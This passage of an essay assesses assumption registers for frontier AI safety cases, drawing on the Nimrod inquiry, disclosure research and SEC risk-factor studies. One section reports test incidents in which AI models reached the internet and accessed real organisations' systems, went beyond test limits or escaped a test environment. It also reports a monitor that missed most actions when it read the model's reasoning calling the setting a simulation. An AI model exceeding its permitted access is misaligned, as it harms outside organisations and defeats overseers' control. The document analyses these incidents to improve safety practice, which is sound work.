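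Haddon-Cave complained that military safety cases treated minor and catastrophic hazards alike, as an unranked list of this sort does. He had also seen safety arguments drawn on charts several yards long, and he warned that readers take false comfort from complexity. Another of Kelly's traps is the "illusion of pictures", in which coloured and hyperlinked diagrams make authors and readers overconfident.

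Law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider make a much broader argument about limited attention. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) quotes the opening of their book of the same name, which calls mandated disclosure perhaps the most common and least successful regulatory technique in American law. Legislators like it because it seems cheap and fits every ideology, and companies prefer it to other kinds of regulation. *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, The Regulatory Review, 2015) argues that it fails because people rarely read disclosures. The facts are complex, and the same lack of expertise that is supposed to justify disclosure also prevents people from using it. Policymakers have tried summaries, charts, scores and simpler wording for decades without much success.

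Ben-Shahar and Schneider distinguish overload, too much information in one disclosure, from accumulation, too many disclosures. The American consumer finance regulator designed a mortgage form that did well in laboratory tests. But a borrower completing a house purchase receives at least 50 forms, often more than a hundred pages in total, and the regulator controls only its own. Ben-Shahar and Schneider compare attention to a common pasture that each lawmaker uses without accounting for the others' use. Even a short, clear assumption register could suffer in the same way if it reaches the reviewer along with a safety framework, a risk report, test results and the safety case itself.

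Ben-Shahar and Schneider's evidence comes mostly from consumers, whereas a reviewer of a safety case is a specialist whose job is to read it. This weakens their point about expertise more than their point about accumulation, since specialists run out of time too. QinetiQ's staff were specialists, and they signed off reports they had not read. Ben-Shahar and Schneider also argue that reliable intermediaries, where they exist, can digest complex information without a disclosure mandate. This is doubtful for frontier AI. A consumer adviser can compare mortgages on the open market, but most of what an outside expert would need to know about a developer's elicitation is inside the company.

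A reply in The Regulatory Review agrees that disclosure mostly fails but attributes this to governments, which have not regulated the market effectively and have let companies use disclosure as cover. A register that developers merely publish would be open to the same criticism. Barnett and Thiergart's proposal is less open to it because a failed expert review would stop development.

### A form to complete

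After enough padding and self-protection, authors may stop seeing the register as a way to find out whether the system is safe. Some defence contractors had reached that point with safety cases. Haddon-Cave reported documents in the same repetitive format, some prepared by secretaries at consultancy firms. Kelly thought the biggest trap was to see producing a document as the goal, because an organisation can then spend a lot of money without improving safety. He also warned of "shelf-ware", a safety case so hard to use that its owners are happy never to open it again.

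Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, had heard similar complaints about the railways several years earlier. He was told that railway companies relied on outside experts, wrote their safety cases mainly to satisfy the regulations and filled them with needless detail. One witness, a former railway inspector, said that auditors concentrated on paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* calls this a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees spend their time arguing that a system is safe and little time making it safe.

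Leveson thinks good intentions would not solve the problem. She studied safety cases after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, when many people were proposing them for American offshore drilling, and examined them in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She later summarised her objections on a mailing list for safety engineers, in the thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, where she put confirmation bias first (Leveson, 2014). People look for evidence that supports what they already believe and tend to discount the rest, so an author whose task is to argue that a system is safe will find reasons to think so. Reviewers share the bias and may accept a fluent argument because it sounds good. Hobbs (2015) goes further in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, claiming that earlier research has shown that producing a safety case free of this bias is extremely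 difficult, or even impossible.

Whether an assumption register directs attention to what could be wrong depends on how the author fills it in. An author who is sure that the model is safe will tend to write down each assumption with the best reason for accepting it. The belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" could have been entered this way, with 30 years of flying as its support, and a tired reviewer might have found that convincing.

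Leveson also doubts that regulators could find enough qualified people. If applicants may use any kind of argument, reviewers must be able to evaluate every kind, and she did not think she could do this well herself. A European regulator once told her that the systems in his industry had become too complex for his staff to understand in detail, so they relied on the applicants' calculations of risk. When she asked how they could tell whether the calculations were right, he had no answer.

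A regulator needs enough inspectors as well as expert ones. By her figures, Norway had about 100 highly trained staff working on compliance and audits for 105 offshore installations, and Britain had roughly one inspector per installation. The United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations, or one for every 58. There are far fewer frontier AI developers than oil rigs, so the ratio could be much better for AI. But a regulator would have to recruit from the same small pool of specialists as the developers.

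### The price of an honest entry

So far the mechanisms have mostly been matters of habit and limited time. A developer may also work out that honesty doesn't pay.

Illustration 2 uses invented numbers. A developer knows that its elicitation was weak. If it records this in the register, the regulator will require more testing, and the delay will cost 10. If it omits the entry, it pays a penalty P only if someone discovers the omission, which happens one time in five, so the expected cost is P/5. Disclosure is therefore cheaper only if P exceeds 50. More generally, if disclosure costs C and the chance of discovery is q, the penalty must exceed C/q.

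A better chance of discovery reduces the penalty required. If someone uncovers half of all omissions, a penalty just above 20 is enough. Burying the weakness in a long register makes discovery less likely and so raises the penalty required. Suppose the developer writes a vague entry in the list of 200 from Illustration 1, and a reviewer who examines the entry will always see the problem. The chance of discovery is then one in ten, so the penalty has to exceed 100.

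The calculation is much less favourable to a rule that halts development when an assumption is poorly justified. An honest entry then costs the company as much as the halt does, which might be 1,000 instead of 10. If the chance of discovery is still one in five, the penalty for omission must exceed 5,000, and a regulator may struggle to collect five times the value of a company's main project.

The problem is worse under Barnett and Thiergart's rule. If a discovered omission leads only to the same halt as a frank entry, a developer who discloses a weakness loses 1,000 for certain, while one who omits it has a one-in-five chance of losing 1,000, an expected loss of 200. Making the halt longer doesn't help, because it raises both losses in proportion. The rule would need a further penalty for concealment, worth more than 4,000 on these numbers, or a way of discovering nearly every omission.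 The milder version, in which a weak entry leads only to more testing, burdens developers less and gives them less reason to hide the weakness.

Companies' actual decisions are messier than this calculation. Some employees will insist on a frank entry whatever the consequences, and others may report an omission, which raises the chance of discovery. A developer that expects to pay for the harm its model causes also has a reason to want its weak assumptions found. The calculation also covers only deliberate omissions, because no penalty can make a developer disclose an assumption it hasn't noticed.

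### How much is known

The Nimrod safety case shows that a compulsory safety case can fail in the ways sceptics describe. It is a single case, investigated because the aircraft had exploded, so it can't show how often this happens. Haddon-Cave's twelve faults cover military safety cases in general and Lord Cullen's evidence comes from another industry, which makes the Nimrod seem less exceptional, but neither man counted how many safety cases were bad. Hawkins, writing in 2025, still considers practice mixed, with clear examples of good work and many more in which organisations don't use safety cases effectively.

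The evidence on the other side is little better. Habli and colleagues looked for serious research into whether safety cases are a better use of effort than other safety work, and found very little. The main study relied on published literature and interviews, and reports of successful projects were little more than detailed anecdotes. Habli and colleagues warn that the field risks a crisis of legitimacy. All three work at the University of York, where much of the method originated, so they had no obvious motive to play down its record.

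They also say that missing evidence does not show that safety cases fail. Companies rarely publish them, researchers can't easily arrange a control group, and most other safety practices are equally untested. Habli and colleagues think it very unlikely that safety cases have no effect, since at a minimum they cost money that could have gone to other safety work. They therefore want researchers to compare rival explanations of how safety cases change what engineers do, including some quite negative ones. Sceptics and proponents of assumption registers have offered such explanations, but nobody seems to have compared them.

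Leveson notes that civil aviation and the US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, have excellent records and use prescriptive rules instead of safety cases. This comparison is weak evidence. In the same thread, she cautioned against crediting Britain's good accident figures to safety cases, because the figures were good long before safety cases existed and industries differ in many ways. The same objection applies to aviation and submarines. Prescriptive rules also need experience to draw on, and frontier AI has very little.

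### Haddon-Cave's remedy

Haddon-Cave, whose report gives the sceptics their best example, did not share their conclusion. In a 2017 speech he called safety cases invaluable when people use them properly, and in 2009 he had recommended that the ministry keep them in a different form, renamed "Risk Cases" so that authors would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. Each aircraft type would have one concise Risk Case, owned by the regulator and backed by a single risk register, for its whole life. The regulator and the armed services would write it themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. It would offer "reasonable confirmation" that risks were as low as reasonably practicable, a more modest claim than that the system is safe.

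He summarised the principles in the acronym SHAPED: succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite. He told Oil & Gas UK's *Piper 25* conference that the government had accepted almost all of the review's 84 recommendations.

Most of the reforms correspond to a fault on his list. A succinct document leaves less room for padding, and a proportionate one gives the serious risks more space. Maintenance crews might have told the authors about fuel leaks. It is less clear whether the reforms worked. The ministry's regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, later commissioned research into how organisations implement air system safety cases and how effective they are, according to its *MASSC Issue 3*.

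Home-grown writing is the principle that transfers least well to frontier AI. The ministry had let outsiders write about an aircraft that its own people understood better. AI developers already write their own safety cases but often lack an outsider with the power to object. Even for the Nimrod, in-house work was no guarantee of a sound assessment, since the ministry's own project team rated Hazard 73 "Tolerable".

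Brevity is easier to carry over to a register, but it conflicts with the demand for a complete list. Lord Cullen thought that a railway safety case needn't contain the details of each risk, as long as it included a reference to them. A register could similarly list a few critical assumptions and refer to the rest elsewhere. Whoever wrote it would still have to choose the few, and in 2004 people who thought the Nimrod was "safe anyway" might well have left out the hot-air duct.

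## Whether authors can list assumptions they have not noticed

The most dangerous premise in a safety case may be one that its author has never thought about, and requiring the author to list assumptions will not bring it to mind. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, raises a similar objection to the lists of threats in five AI developers' published safety frameworks. Even if a developer asks the smartest people it knows for their most plausible disaster scenarios and turns these into a list of warning signs, the list will omit whatever none of them imagined.

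An author can fail to notice a premise for different reasons, and these affect what a register can do about it:

- **Nobody has conceived of it.** No one inside or outside the company could name the premise if asked.
- **It seems too obvious to write down.** The author would agree with it at once if someone stated it. The belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" was a premise of this kind.
- **Someone else knows it.** A colleague, contractor or outside expert could name it, but the author could not. Collman and colleagues report that the petroleum industry often counts a risk as "unknown" if the organisation did not expect it, even if somebody there knew about it.

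### Test machines that were online

People who run capture-the-flag tests need to be sure that the model can reach only simulated targets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that, in July 2026, uncovered three incidents in which a Claude model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic added a fourth incident in a fuller assessment that September. All four happened in tests built by one outside company, Irregular. In the incident with the most serious effects, the model got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data.

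The prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. According to Anthropic, neither company knew this until the July review. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that keeping models off the internet during testing was a matter of "basic control measures". People can easily assume that someone has already taken such a basic measure. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* puts the rate of such incidents at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually late in a run, so testers could run thousands of simulations without discovering that the premise was false.

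The premise was written in every prompt as information for the model, but apparently nobody had checked whether it was true. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

The register in the cyberattack example would not have caught this. Its rows cover the threats, the test tasks and the elicitation, and a developer could fill them all in well without mentioning the network connection. A row that read "the test machines cannot reach the internet" might have caught it, because the author would have had to enter support for the claim, and a sentence in a prompt is obviously poor support. Anthropic says that carefully checking every route to the internet before the tests began is one of the steps that would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

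A fixed rule could make authors list that assumption even if they thought it too obvious to include, much as a rule could have made engineers list every unprotected conversion on Ariane 5. For example, a rule could require developers to list every factual statement that a test prompt makes about the model's surroundings. Anthropic would then have had to list the false statement about internet access in its prompts.

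Anthropic's new practices include verifying the isolation before every evaluation and stating boundaries in prompts as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still applies if the connection is open, when "You do not have internet access" would be false. The safety of the test then depends partly on whether the model obeys, which is another assumption to list.

In a separate set of tests that began on 25 July, the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. OpenAI (2026), whose model GPT-5.6 Sol took part, reports that the prompt listed the simulated networks in scope and several systems out of scope. But nobody explicitly told the models which uses of the open internet were allowed. The institute identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test's limits, two of them involving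 OpenAI's model, and named the missing instruction as a possible contributing cause. A human tester would probably have understood that the connection was there for fetching tools. The prompt didn't state this premise, so the rule about listing statements in prompts would not have caught it.

Anthropic's first account of its own incidents also depended on a premise that it later withdrew. In July it called them closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models' written reasoning had described the real systems as part of a simulation. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. By then its researchers had restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points within the incident and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model's behaviour did not change much until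 the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic already knew that a model's written reasoning can be incomplete, and it attributes the mistake to its wish to disclose the incidents quickly, so haste can lead people to overlook a premise they would otherwise question.

### When someone else knows

Anthropic blames the open connection on a misunderstanding with Irregular, which says some of its tests need controlled internet access to be realistic. An Irregular engineer may have known that this environment was online while Anthropic's staff, including anyone writing an assumption register, believed it was sealed. Anthropic's statement that neither company was aware of the misconfiguration suggests otherwise, but the public accounts do not settle the matter. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* reports complaints from security experts that Irregular left key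 questions unanswered.

Irregular now plans to agree with its customers on each test's "setup, assumptions, and parameters" and to document them. This would be a small register shared by two companies. It could expose a disagreement that neither company would find in its own register, since each would see what the other had assumed.

Irregular also assumed that the name of a fictional target company did not belong to anyone real. But the name matched a real domain, and some models attacked the real site. Irregular says it typically runs a background check on such names, but its initial review missed the match. Irregular already knew that names could clash, so listing the assumption in a register would have helped only if it led to a better or later check. New domains appear constantly, so Irregular now wants to recheck the names before each run.

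### Exercises that look for hidden premises

Intelligence analysts often use assumptions to fill gaps in their information. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets analytic standards for US intelligence agencies, requires analysts to distinguish their assumptions from the evidence. This makes them label the assumptions they have noticed. To find others, analysts learn a technique called the key assumptions check. They write down a conclusion, ask what must be true for it to hold, and challenge each answer.

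Working backwards from a conclusion to what would make it true is a good way to recover a premise that seems too obvious to mention. For example, the conclusion "this cybersecurity test cannot harm anyone outside it" requires that the test machines cannot reach outside systems, that the model will leave those systems alone, or that something will stop it in time. An author who lists all of these possibilities has to write down that the machines are isolated, however obvious it seems.

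The check is much less useful for a premise nobody has thought of. In the cyberattack example, it leads back to the entry "we have considered all relevant threats", which doesn't help the author find a missing attack route.

Management researchers have run experiments on whether structured disagreement helps groups produce better assumptions. They usually compare three methods. In the consensus method, members discuss a problem until they agree. In devil's advocacy, some members criticise a plan the others proposed. In dialectical inquiry, one subgroup proposes a plan and states its assumptions, another builds a rival plan on contradictory assumptions, and the two debate.

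In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan had groups analyse a business case using dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy or consensus, and judges rated the resulting assumptions and plans. Both methods based on conflict did better than consensus, and dialectical inquiry produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy. *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) then compared the groups' assumptions with those of their own members. Consensus groups did not do significantly better than their average member. Devil's advocacy groups did better than their average member but not their best one. Only dialectical inquiry groups did significantly better than their best member.

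A team that fills in its register at a meeting, adding whatever everyone agrees on, is using something close to the consensus method. On this evidence, a typical member writing alone might produce an equally good list. A developer could instead have one subgroup defend the safety case while another argues from the opposite premise, for instance that the testers brought out much less capability than an attacker could.

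Later studies disagree about which form of conflict is better. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* (Stone, Sivitanides and Magro) studied 25 groups and found that devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than dialectical inquiry, but groups using it took longer to plan. *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) reviewed 52 studies from the previous fifty years. The experiments, mostly on students, favoured devil's advocacy, while case and field studies of practising managers supported dialectical inquiry.

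It is also unclear how well these methods would work inside a company. Chanin and Simko (1991), in *The Boundaries Extended*, repeated the 1986 design with a business simulation game instead of the written case, using 16 groups of students and eight groups of managers. Groups using dialectical inquiry invested more in plant and research, which Chanin and Simko took as a sign of better long-term planning. However, they did not rate the groups' assumptions, and a group can invest more without having found a hidden premise. They also doubted that a company could find people willing to argue the complete opposite of a plan. They proposed instead that each subgroup present the other's recommendations, so that nobody defends their own work.

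In the experiments that rated assumptions, a high rating means that judges thought a group's assumptions were good. The group could still have missed the one premise that would make the plan fail. Researchers would learn more about registers by hiding a false premise in a safety case and counting how many groups find it.

Another popular exercise is the premortem, in which people imagine that their plan has already failed and explain why. In the studies summarised in *Problems with Premortems* (2021), the exercise reduced overconfidence but made people more likely to blame causes outside their control, such as bad luck, than their own skill or effort. That is a serious drawback for a register, because it could produce more of the defensive entries that sceptics expect. For example, a developer who imagined that its model had helped with a cyberattack might write "attackers had secret methods"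 and leave out "our testers did not try hard enough".

### A second author

A small study in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) suggests how much a second reader can add. Two reviewers independently looked for faulty reasoning in three safety cases, which covered a plan to let aircraft fly closer together vertically in European airspace, a radioactive waste store in Switzerland, and European air traffic management as a whole. They then compared notes and agreed on which of their comments identified real fallacies.

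The two reviewers found 45 fallacies between them. Reviewer A found 27 and reviewer B found 26, but only 8 were on both lists. The lists differed partly because the aircraft separation case repeated one bad inference many times, and reviewer A stopped marking it after the first few. The following figures exclude the whole category that contains this inference, which makes the comparison fairer.

| Safety case | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both | Total |
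|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft separation | 10 | 3 | 0 | 13 |
| Waste store | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole airspace | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| All three | 22 | 11 | 4 | 29 |

The two reviewers, A and B, agreed on only 4 of the 29 fallacies they found between them. Adding B's findings to A's raised the total by about a third, but adding A's to B's would have raised it far more, so the choice of second reviewer matters. Greenwell and colleagues suggest that A may have found a wider variety of fallacies because A had more experience with logic.

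The overlap can also be used to estimate roughly how many flaws both reviewers missed. Suppose a safety case contains N flaws. Reviewer A finds a of them, reviewer B finds b, and m are on both lists. If the reviewers work independently and all flaws are equally easy to find, B should find about the same share of the flaws A found as of all the flaws, so m/a ≈ b/N and N ≈ ab/m. For the whole-airspace case, this gives 10 × 8 / 4 = 20 flaws. The reviewers found 14, so about six would remain. For the aircraft separation case, m is zero if we set aside the repeated category, and the formula gives no finite estimate.

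These numbers are too small for a reliable estimate. Both reviewers also tend to catch the flaws that are easiest to spot, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Even so, a regulator could ask two people to write registers separately and then compare them. If the registers had little in common, the regulator would have good reason to think that both authors had missed a lot.

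Greenwell and colleagues were looking for fallacies, but some of what they found resembles unlisted assumptions. The whole-airspace arguments moved from the safety of each region to the safety of the whole. This relied on the unstated premise that no danger is added when a controller hands an aircraft to a colleague in the next region. Both reviewers noticed the gap. Outside reviewers also found gaps that DeepMind had left in the scheming case.

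A second author helps less if both people share blind spots. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each author misses half of the important assumptions. If their misses are unrelated, together they miss only a quarter. But suppose both miss the same 40 per cent, because they trained in the same field and trust the same supplier, and each independently misses one in six of the rest. Each still misses half, but together they miss about 42 per cent.

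Three competitors, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, all found that their models had reached the internet in tests run by Irregular. All three relied on the same supplier for the test environment, so the number of customers was not evidence that three people had checked the connection independently.

Events outside the company helped Anthropic find its mistake. It started its review two days after OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a different test environment. Anthropic's first search relied on AI agents and missed a set of transcripts. Gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator, made staff look again in August, and they found the missing transcripts, which included the fourth incident.

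Anthropic's later experiments suggest that a second reader should see the evidence before reading the first author's reasoning. Its researchers showed separate copies of Claude Mythos 5 individual outputs that the model had received during its incident, without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to interpret the outputs as signs of a real system. In another experiment, an AI monitor reviewing the incident flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions when it could read Mythos 5's reasoning, which called the environment a simulation, but about half when the researchers removed that reasoning.

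These were AI models, and human reviewers may behave differently. But developers who use AI models to review registers face the problem directly, and Leveson's warning about fluent arguments suggests that people are also at risk. A second author has a better chance of noticing what the first took for granted if they write a separate list, working from the test set-up, the transcripts and the top-level claim. If they start from the finished register, they will probably accept much of its framing.

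If somebody else knows the missing premise, the second author's knowledge matters even more than their independence. The network engineer who set up the test machines may be a better choice than another expert in AI evaluation. A developer can also record the suggestions it rejected. The Swiss waste safety case described how a panel of experts had chosen which scenarios to consider, but it did not mention those the panel had left out. Greenwell and colleagues thought it should have named some of these and explained why the panel excluded them. A reviewer could then object to an omission without having to think of the scenario themselves.

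### Premises that nobody has conceived

According to the Swiss safety case, the clay around the waste would be stable enough to meet the safety requirements for at least ten million years. One of its assumptions was that people who might disturb the store in future would have only present-day technology or "moderate developments thereof". Greenwell and colleagues found it hard to see how anyone could avoid this assumption, though they noted that an unforeseen invention could make the analysis worthless. The Swiss authors couldn't describe that invention, but they could write down the limit of what they had considered. A reviewer can use such an entry to decide when to reopen the safety case, but it doesn't make the store safer in the meantime.

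A weaker way to cover the unknown is to state that nothing important is missing. Collman and colleagues point to Anthropic's safety policy of March 2025, in which the company promised a compelling case that no threat outside its evaluations posed a substantial risk. Anthropic also said in the policy that highly persuasive AI was not yet understood well enough to include in its commitments. It had therefore named a possible threat without showing that the risk was small. A reviewer can challenge such a blanket statement by finding a known threat that the developer left out, but cannot name a threat that nobody has imagined.

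Collman and colleagues propose that developers put a number on the risk from unknown dangers, even if it is a guess, and update it as they learn more. This would at least stop a developer from treating an unlisted risk as zero. The number would be more useful if the developer based it partly on how often its earlier safety cases had failed because of a premise missing from the register. New developers would have few earlier cases to count, and a low count might only mean that nobody had looked for failures.

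Accidents and near misses eventually reveal some premises that nobody had thought of. Before its 2026 incidents, Anthropic had never tested how its models behave in a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its limits. It has since added such a test and expects that other gaps remain. The petroleum industry has formal procedures for investigating incidents and near misses so that newly discovered risks enter its records. A register could be updated in the same way, but only after an accident or near miss had exposed the missing premise.

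Until then, protection has to come from safeguards that work even when the list of assumptions is incomplete. Anthropic now has a classifier that blocks an action and ends the task if a model unexpectedly gains internet access. Its builders had to anticipate that a model might get online, but not every misconfiguration, misunderstanding or software flaw that could let it do so.

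## Whether required disclosures stay specific: evidence from company reports

An author who has noticed a premise can still word it so vaguely that a reviewer learns nothing from it. Few safety cases are public, so it is hard to count how often this would happen in assumption registers. Researchers have measured a very similar problem on a large scale in company reports, which are public.

Since 2005 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has made most listed companies describe the main risks to their business in a separate section of the annual report. Companies choose which of these "risk factors" to include and don't have to estimate how likely a risk is or how much damage it would do. Thousands of companies file such lists every year, so researchers can compare them across companies and from year to year, and check whether share prices move when a new list appears.

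Some entries are as generic as sceptics would expect. In 2009 the gun maker Remington Arms warned that factors beyond its control could affect its business, that unknown risks might harm it, and that weather and other acts of God could destroy its inventory.

### Whether the lists reflect real risks

If every list were like Remington's, its length and content would be unrelated to the company's circumstances. Campbell, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings*, tested this on 9,076 annual reports for the fiscal years 2005 to 2008. The average list was 4,902 words long, about 11 per cent of the report. The researchers compiled more than 300 risk-related keywords and sorted them into financial, tax, legal, other economy-wide and other company-specific risks.

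Companies with more debt or a more volatile share price wrote longer lists and wrote more about the kinds of risk they faced. By the study's estimates, a company with debts equal to half its assets gave about 7 percentage points more of its keywords to financial risk than a similar company with no debt. The average share was 13 per cent. Investors also seemed to learn from the lists. When a list was longer than the company's characteristics would predict, the company's share price tended to fall around the release date and to be more volatile over the following year.

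Campbell and colleagues conclude that the lists are not boilerplate on average, but their method supports a slightly weaker conclusion. A heavily indebted company could copy a standard paragraph about debt and get the same keyword count as one that named the loan it might fail to repay. The lists therefore show what kinds of risk a company faces, but the individual entries may still be generic. With an assumption register of the same quality, a reviewer would at least know where to start asking questions.

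Later risk-factor lists were less informative. Beatty, Cheng and Zhang (2019), in *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?*, found that the share, option and bond markets reacted to unexpected risk disclosures from 2006 to 2008, but that these reactions declined significantly from 2009 to 2014. The lists also became worse at predicting companies' future risk of bankruptcy. Investors may have stopped reading the lists, but that would explain only the weaker market reactions, since a list can predict bankruptcy whether or not anyone reads it.

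Beatty and colleagues traced the decline to entries that companies had newly added that year and, in the option and bond markets, also to entries they had dropped. Copied text therefore does not explain the decline, and requiring authors to write fresh entries would not have prevented it. Part of the decline may be due to timing, because the early lists came out just before and during a financial crisis in which many of the listed risks occurred.

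Other researchers have found that changes to a list carry information. In *The Information Content of Risk Factor Disclosures in Quarterly Reports*, companies that updated their risk factors between annual reports had significantly lower share returns around the filing date than companies that did not. *Changes in Risk Factor Disclosures and the Variance Risk Premium* tracks individual risk factors instead of counting words. Larger changes were associated with a lower variance risk premium, a measure of investors' uncertainty about how risky a company is, and this method captured information that word counts missed. A reviewer comparing two versions of a register would probably learn more from which rows changed than from how much longer it became.

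### Long, repetitive and short of facts

In *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017) examined the text of 75,991 annual reports by 10,452 American companies from 1996 to 2013. The median report grew from about 23,000 words to nearly 50,000. Software sorted the text into 150 topics, and three of them accounted for virtually all the growth: risk factors, internal controls (a company's safeguards against accounting errors and fraud), and the fair value and impairment of assets. New rules had expanded what companies must disclose on all three.

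They counted a sentence as boilerplate if it contained a four-word phrase that was extremely common across all companies that year, and as "sticky" if it contained an eight-word phrase from the same company's previous report. They also counted specific terms (people, places, organisations, times and numbers) and informative numbers, which exclude dates and section numbers. These are the medians for the three topics, and for all text outside the category of compliance with accounting and disclosure rules.

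| Text | Boilerplate | Sticky | Specific terms per 1,000 words | Informative numbers per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk factors | 29% | 86% | 14 | 1 |
| Internal controls | 87% | 90% | 26 | 4 |
| Fair value and impairment | 36% | 84% | 19 | 6 |
| All text outside compliance | 23% | 65% | 54 | 19 |

Risk factors contain only slightly more stock phrases than ordinary text, but about a quarter as many specific terms and hardly any numbers. Companies mostly describe their risks in their own words but include few facts, so a check for copied phrases would miss much of the problem. An entry such as "our experienced evaluation team applied a rigorous and evolving set of elicitation methods" might share no phrase with any rival's register and still contain no useful information for a reviewer.

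The repetition is harder to judge, because if a risk hasn't changed, last year's description may still be the best one. Dyer and colleagues say they did not measure usefulness directly, and Miller (2017), in *Discussion of "the evolution of 10-K textual disclosure"*, advises caution about drawing strong conclusions from any single finding in so broad a study.

The rule seems to have caused much of the extra length. Risk-factor text grew gradually until 2004, jumped when the requirement took effect in 2005, and kept growing. By 2013 the median length had risen by almost 2,300 words. A comparison set of 16,038 annual reports from companies outside the United States, which the rule did not cover, had almost no text on this topic before or after the change.

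When all companies had to describe their risks, those with the least to report wrote the most generic text. Dyer and colleagues compared the fifth of companies whose share prices were most volatile to the fifth whose prices were least volatile. The volatile companies were already describing their risks at length and added relatively little. The stable companies added a lot, and their text was more repetitive, contained more boilerplate and included fewer numbers.

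Every developer of a frontier model relies on assumptions that matter to its safety case, so in this respect developers resemble the volatile companies. The danger of boilerplate is greater for individual rows. If a regulator's template demands an entry on a subject that hardly matters to a particular safety case, the author will have to write something anyway.

### Companies that had kept quiet

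Some companies listed their risks long before 2005 because a 1995 American law gave them a reason to. The law protects a company from certain lawsuits over a forecast that turns out wrong, if the company included "meaningful cautionary statements" with the forecast. Companies that expected to be sued therefore had more to gain from a good list.

Nelson and Pritchard (2014), in *Carrot or Stick?*, used this difference to compare voluntary with mandatory disclosure. They followed the annual reports of two groups of companies from 1996 to 2010, one at high risk of a securities fraud suit and the other at low risk. For each list they measured length in words, similarity to the previous year's list, and reading difficulty, judged by sentence and word length.

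While disclosure was voluntary, companies at high risk of a lawsuit disclosed more than low-risk companies, revised their disclosures more and used more readable language. After disclosure became mandatory in 2005, the low-risk companies lengthened their disclosures, revised them more each year and made them easier to read, so the two groups became more alike. Nelson and Pritchard conclude that voluntary disclosure was not a substitute for a mandate among companies at low risk of a lawsuit.

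This seems to conflict with the finding that stable companies responded with boilerplate, but the two studies measured different things. Nelson and Pritchard defined low risk by lawsuits and compared low-risk companies with their own earlier reports, while Dyer and colleagues defined it by share prices and compared stable companies with volatile ones. A company that used to write a paragraph and now writes ten pages has improved on its earlier reports, even if the ten pages are vaguer than a riskier company's.

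Nelson and Pritchard's three measures also capture little about substance. A long, freshly worded, readable paragraph of generalities would score well on all of them. However, they also tested whether the lists helped predict how risky a company's shares would be. In the voluntary period, lists from companies at high risk of a lawsuit were significantly more informative than the others. After the mandate, there was no statistically significant difference. This could be because the low-risk companies' lists became more informative or because the high-risk companies' lists became less so. The changes in wording suggest that improvement among the low-risk companies explains at least part of it.

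This is fairly good, though limited, evidence for making disclosure mandatory. A duty to disclose made reticent companies write something and keep it current, which proponents of a register also want, but it didn't make them state facts.

### What specific entries are worth

Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, use two sentences about an imaginary company to show why specific details matter. In one, its China business relies heavily on Microsoft for supply. In the other, one of its geographic segments relies heavily on one supplier. Only the first sentence gives investors the name of a supplier they can look up.

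The specificity score is the share of words in a risk-factor section that are names of people, places or organisations, sums of money, percentages, dates or times. Software counted these terms in 14,865 annual reports from 2006 to 2011, and the average score was about five words in a hundred. Accounting students also rated a sample of the sections, to check whether the score matched what readers would call specific. Across 94 responses, their ratings had a moderate correlation of 0.51 with the software's scores.

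Share prices moved more in the three days around a report's release when its risk section was more specific, but the effect was small. An increase of one standard deviation in the specificity score was associated with an extra movement of 0.08 percentage points, compared with an average movement of 4 per cent. Trading volume rose by about 2 per cent, although the statistical evidence for that was weaker. Sums of money and dates contributed most, while names and places had no statistically significant effect as a group.

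Companies that write specifically may differ from others in ways that also affect their share prices. Hope and colleagues therefore tested whether each company's score from its 2006 report predicted its price movements between 2001 and 2004, before the section was compulsory. It did not, which suggests that the score doesn't merely reflect a permanent feature of the company.

Hope and colleagues also studied professional readers, who are more like the reviewer of a safety case. Since 2007 the bank Morgan Stanley has required its analysts to give an optimistic and a pessimistic valuation of each company along with their main one. If analysts understand a company's risks, a wider gap between the optimistic and pessimistic valuations should go with a larger error in the main valuation a year later. In 627 cases, the study found this pattern for companies whose risk sections were in the most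 specific fifth but not for those in the least specific fifth. The sample is small and comes from one bank, but the result suggests that specific disclosures help experts judge how uncertain to be.

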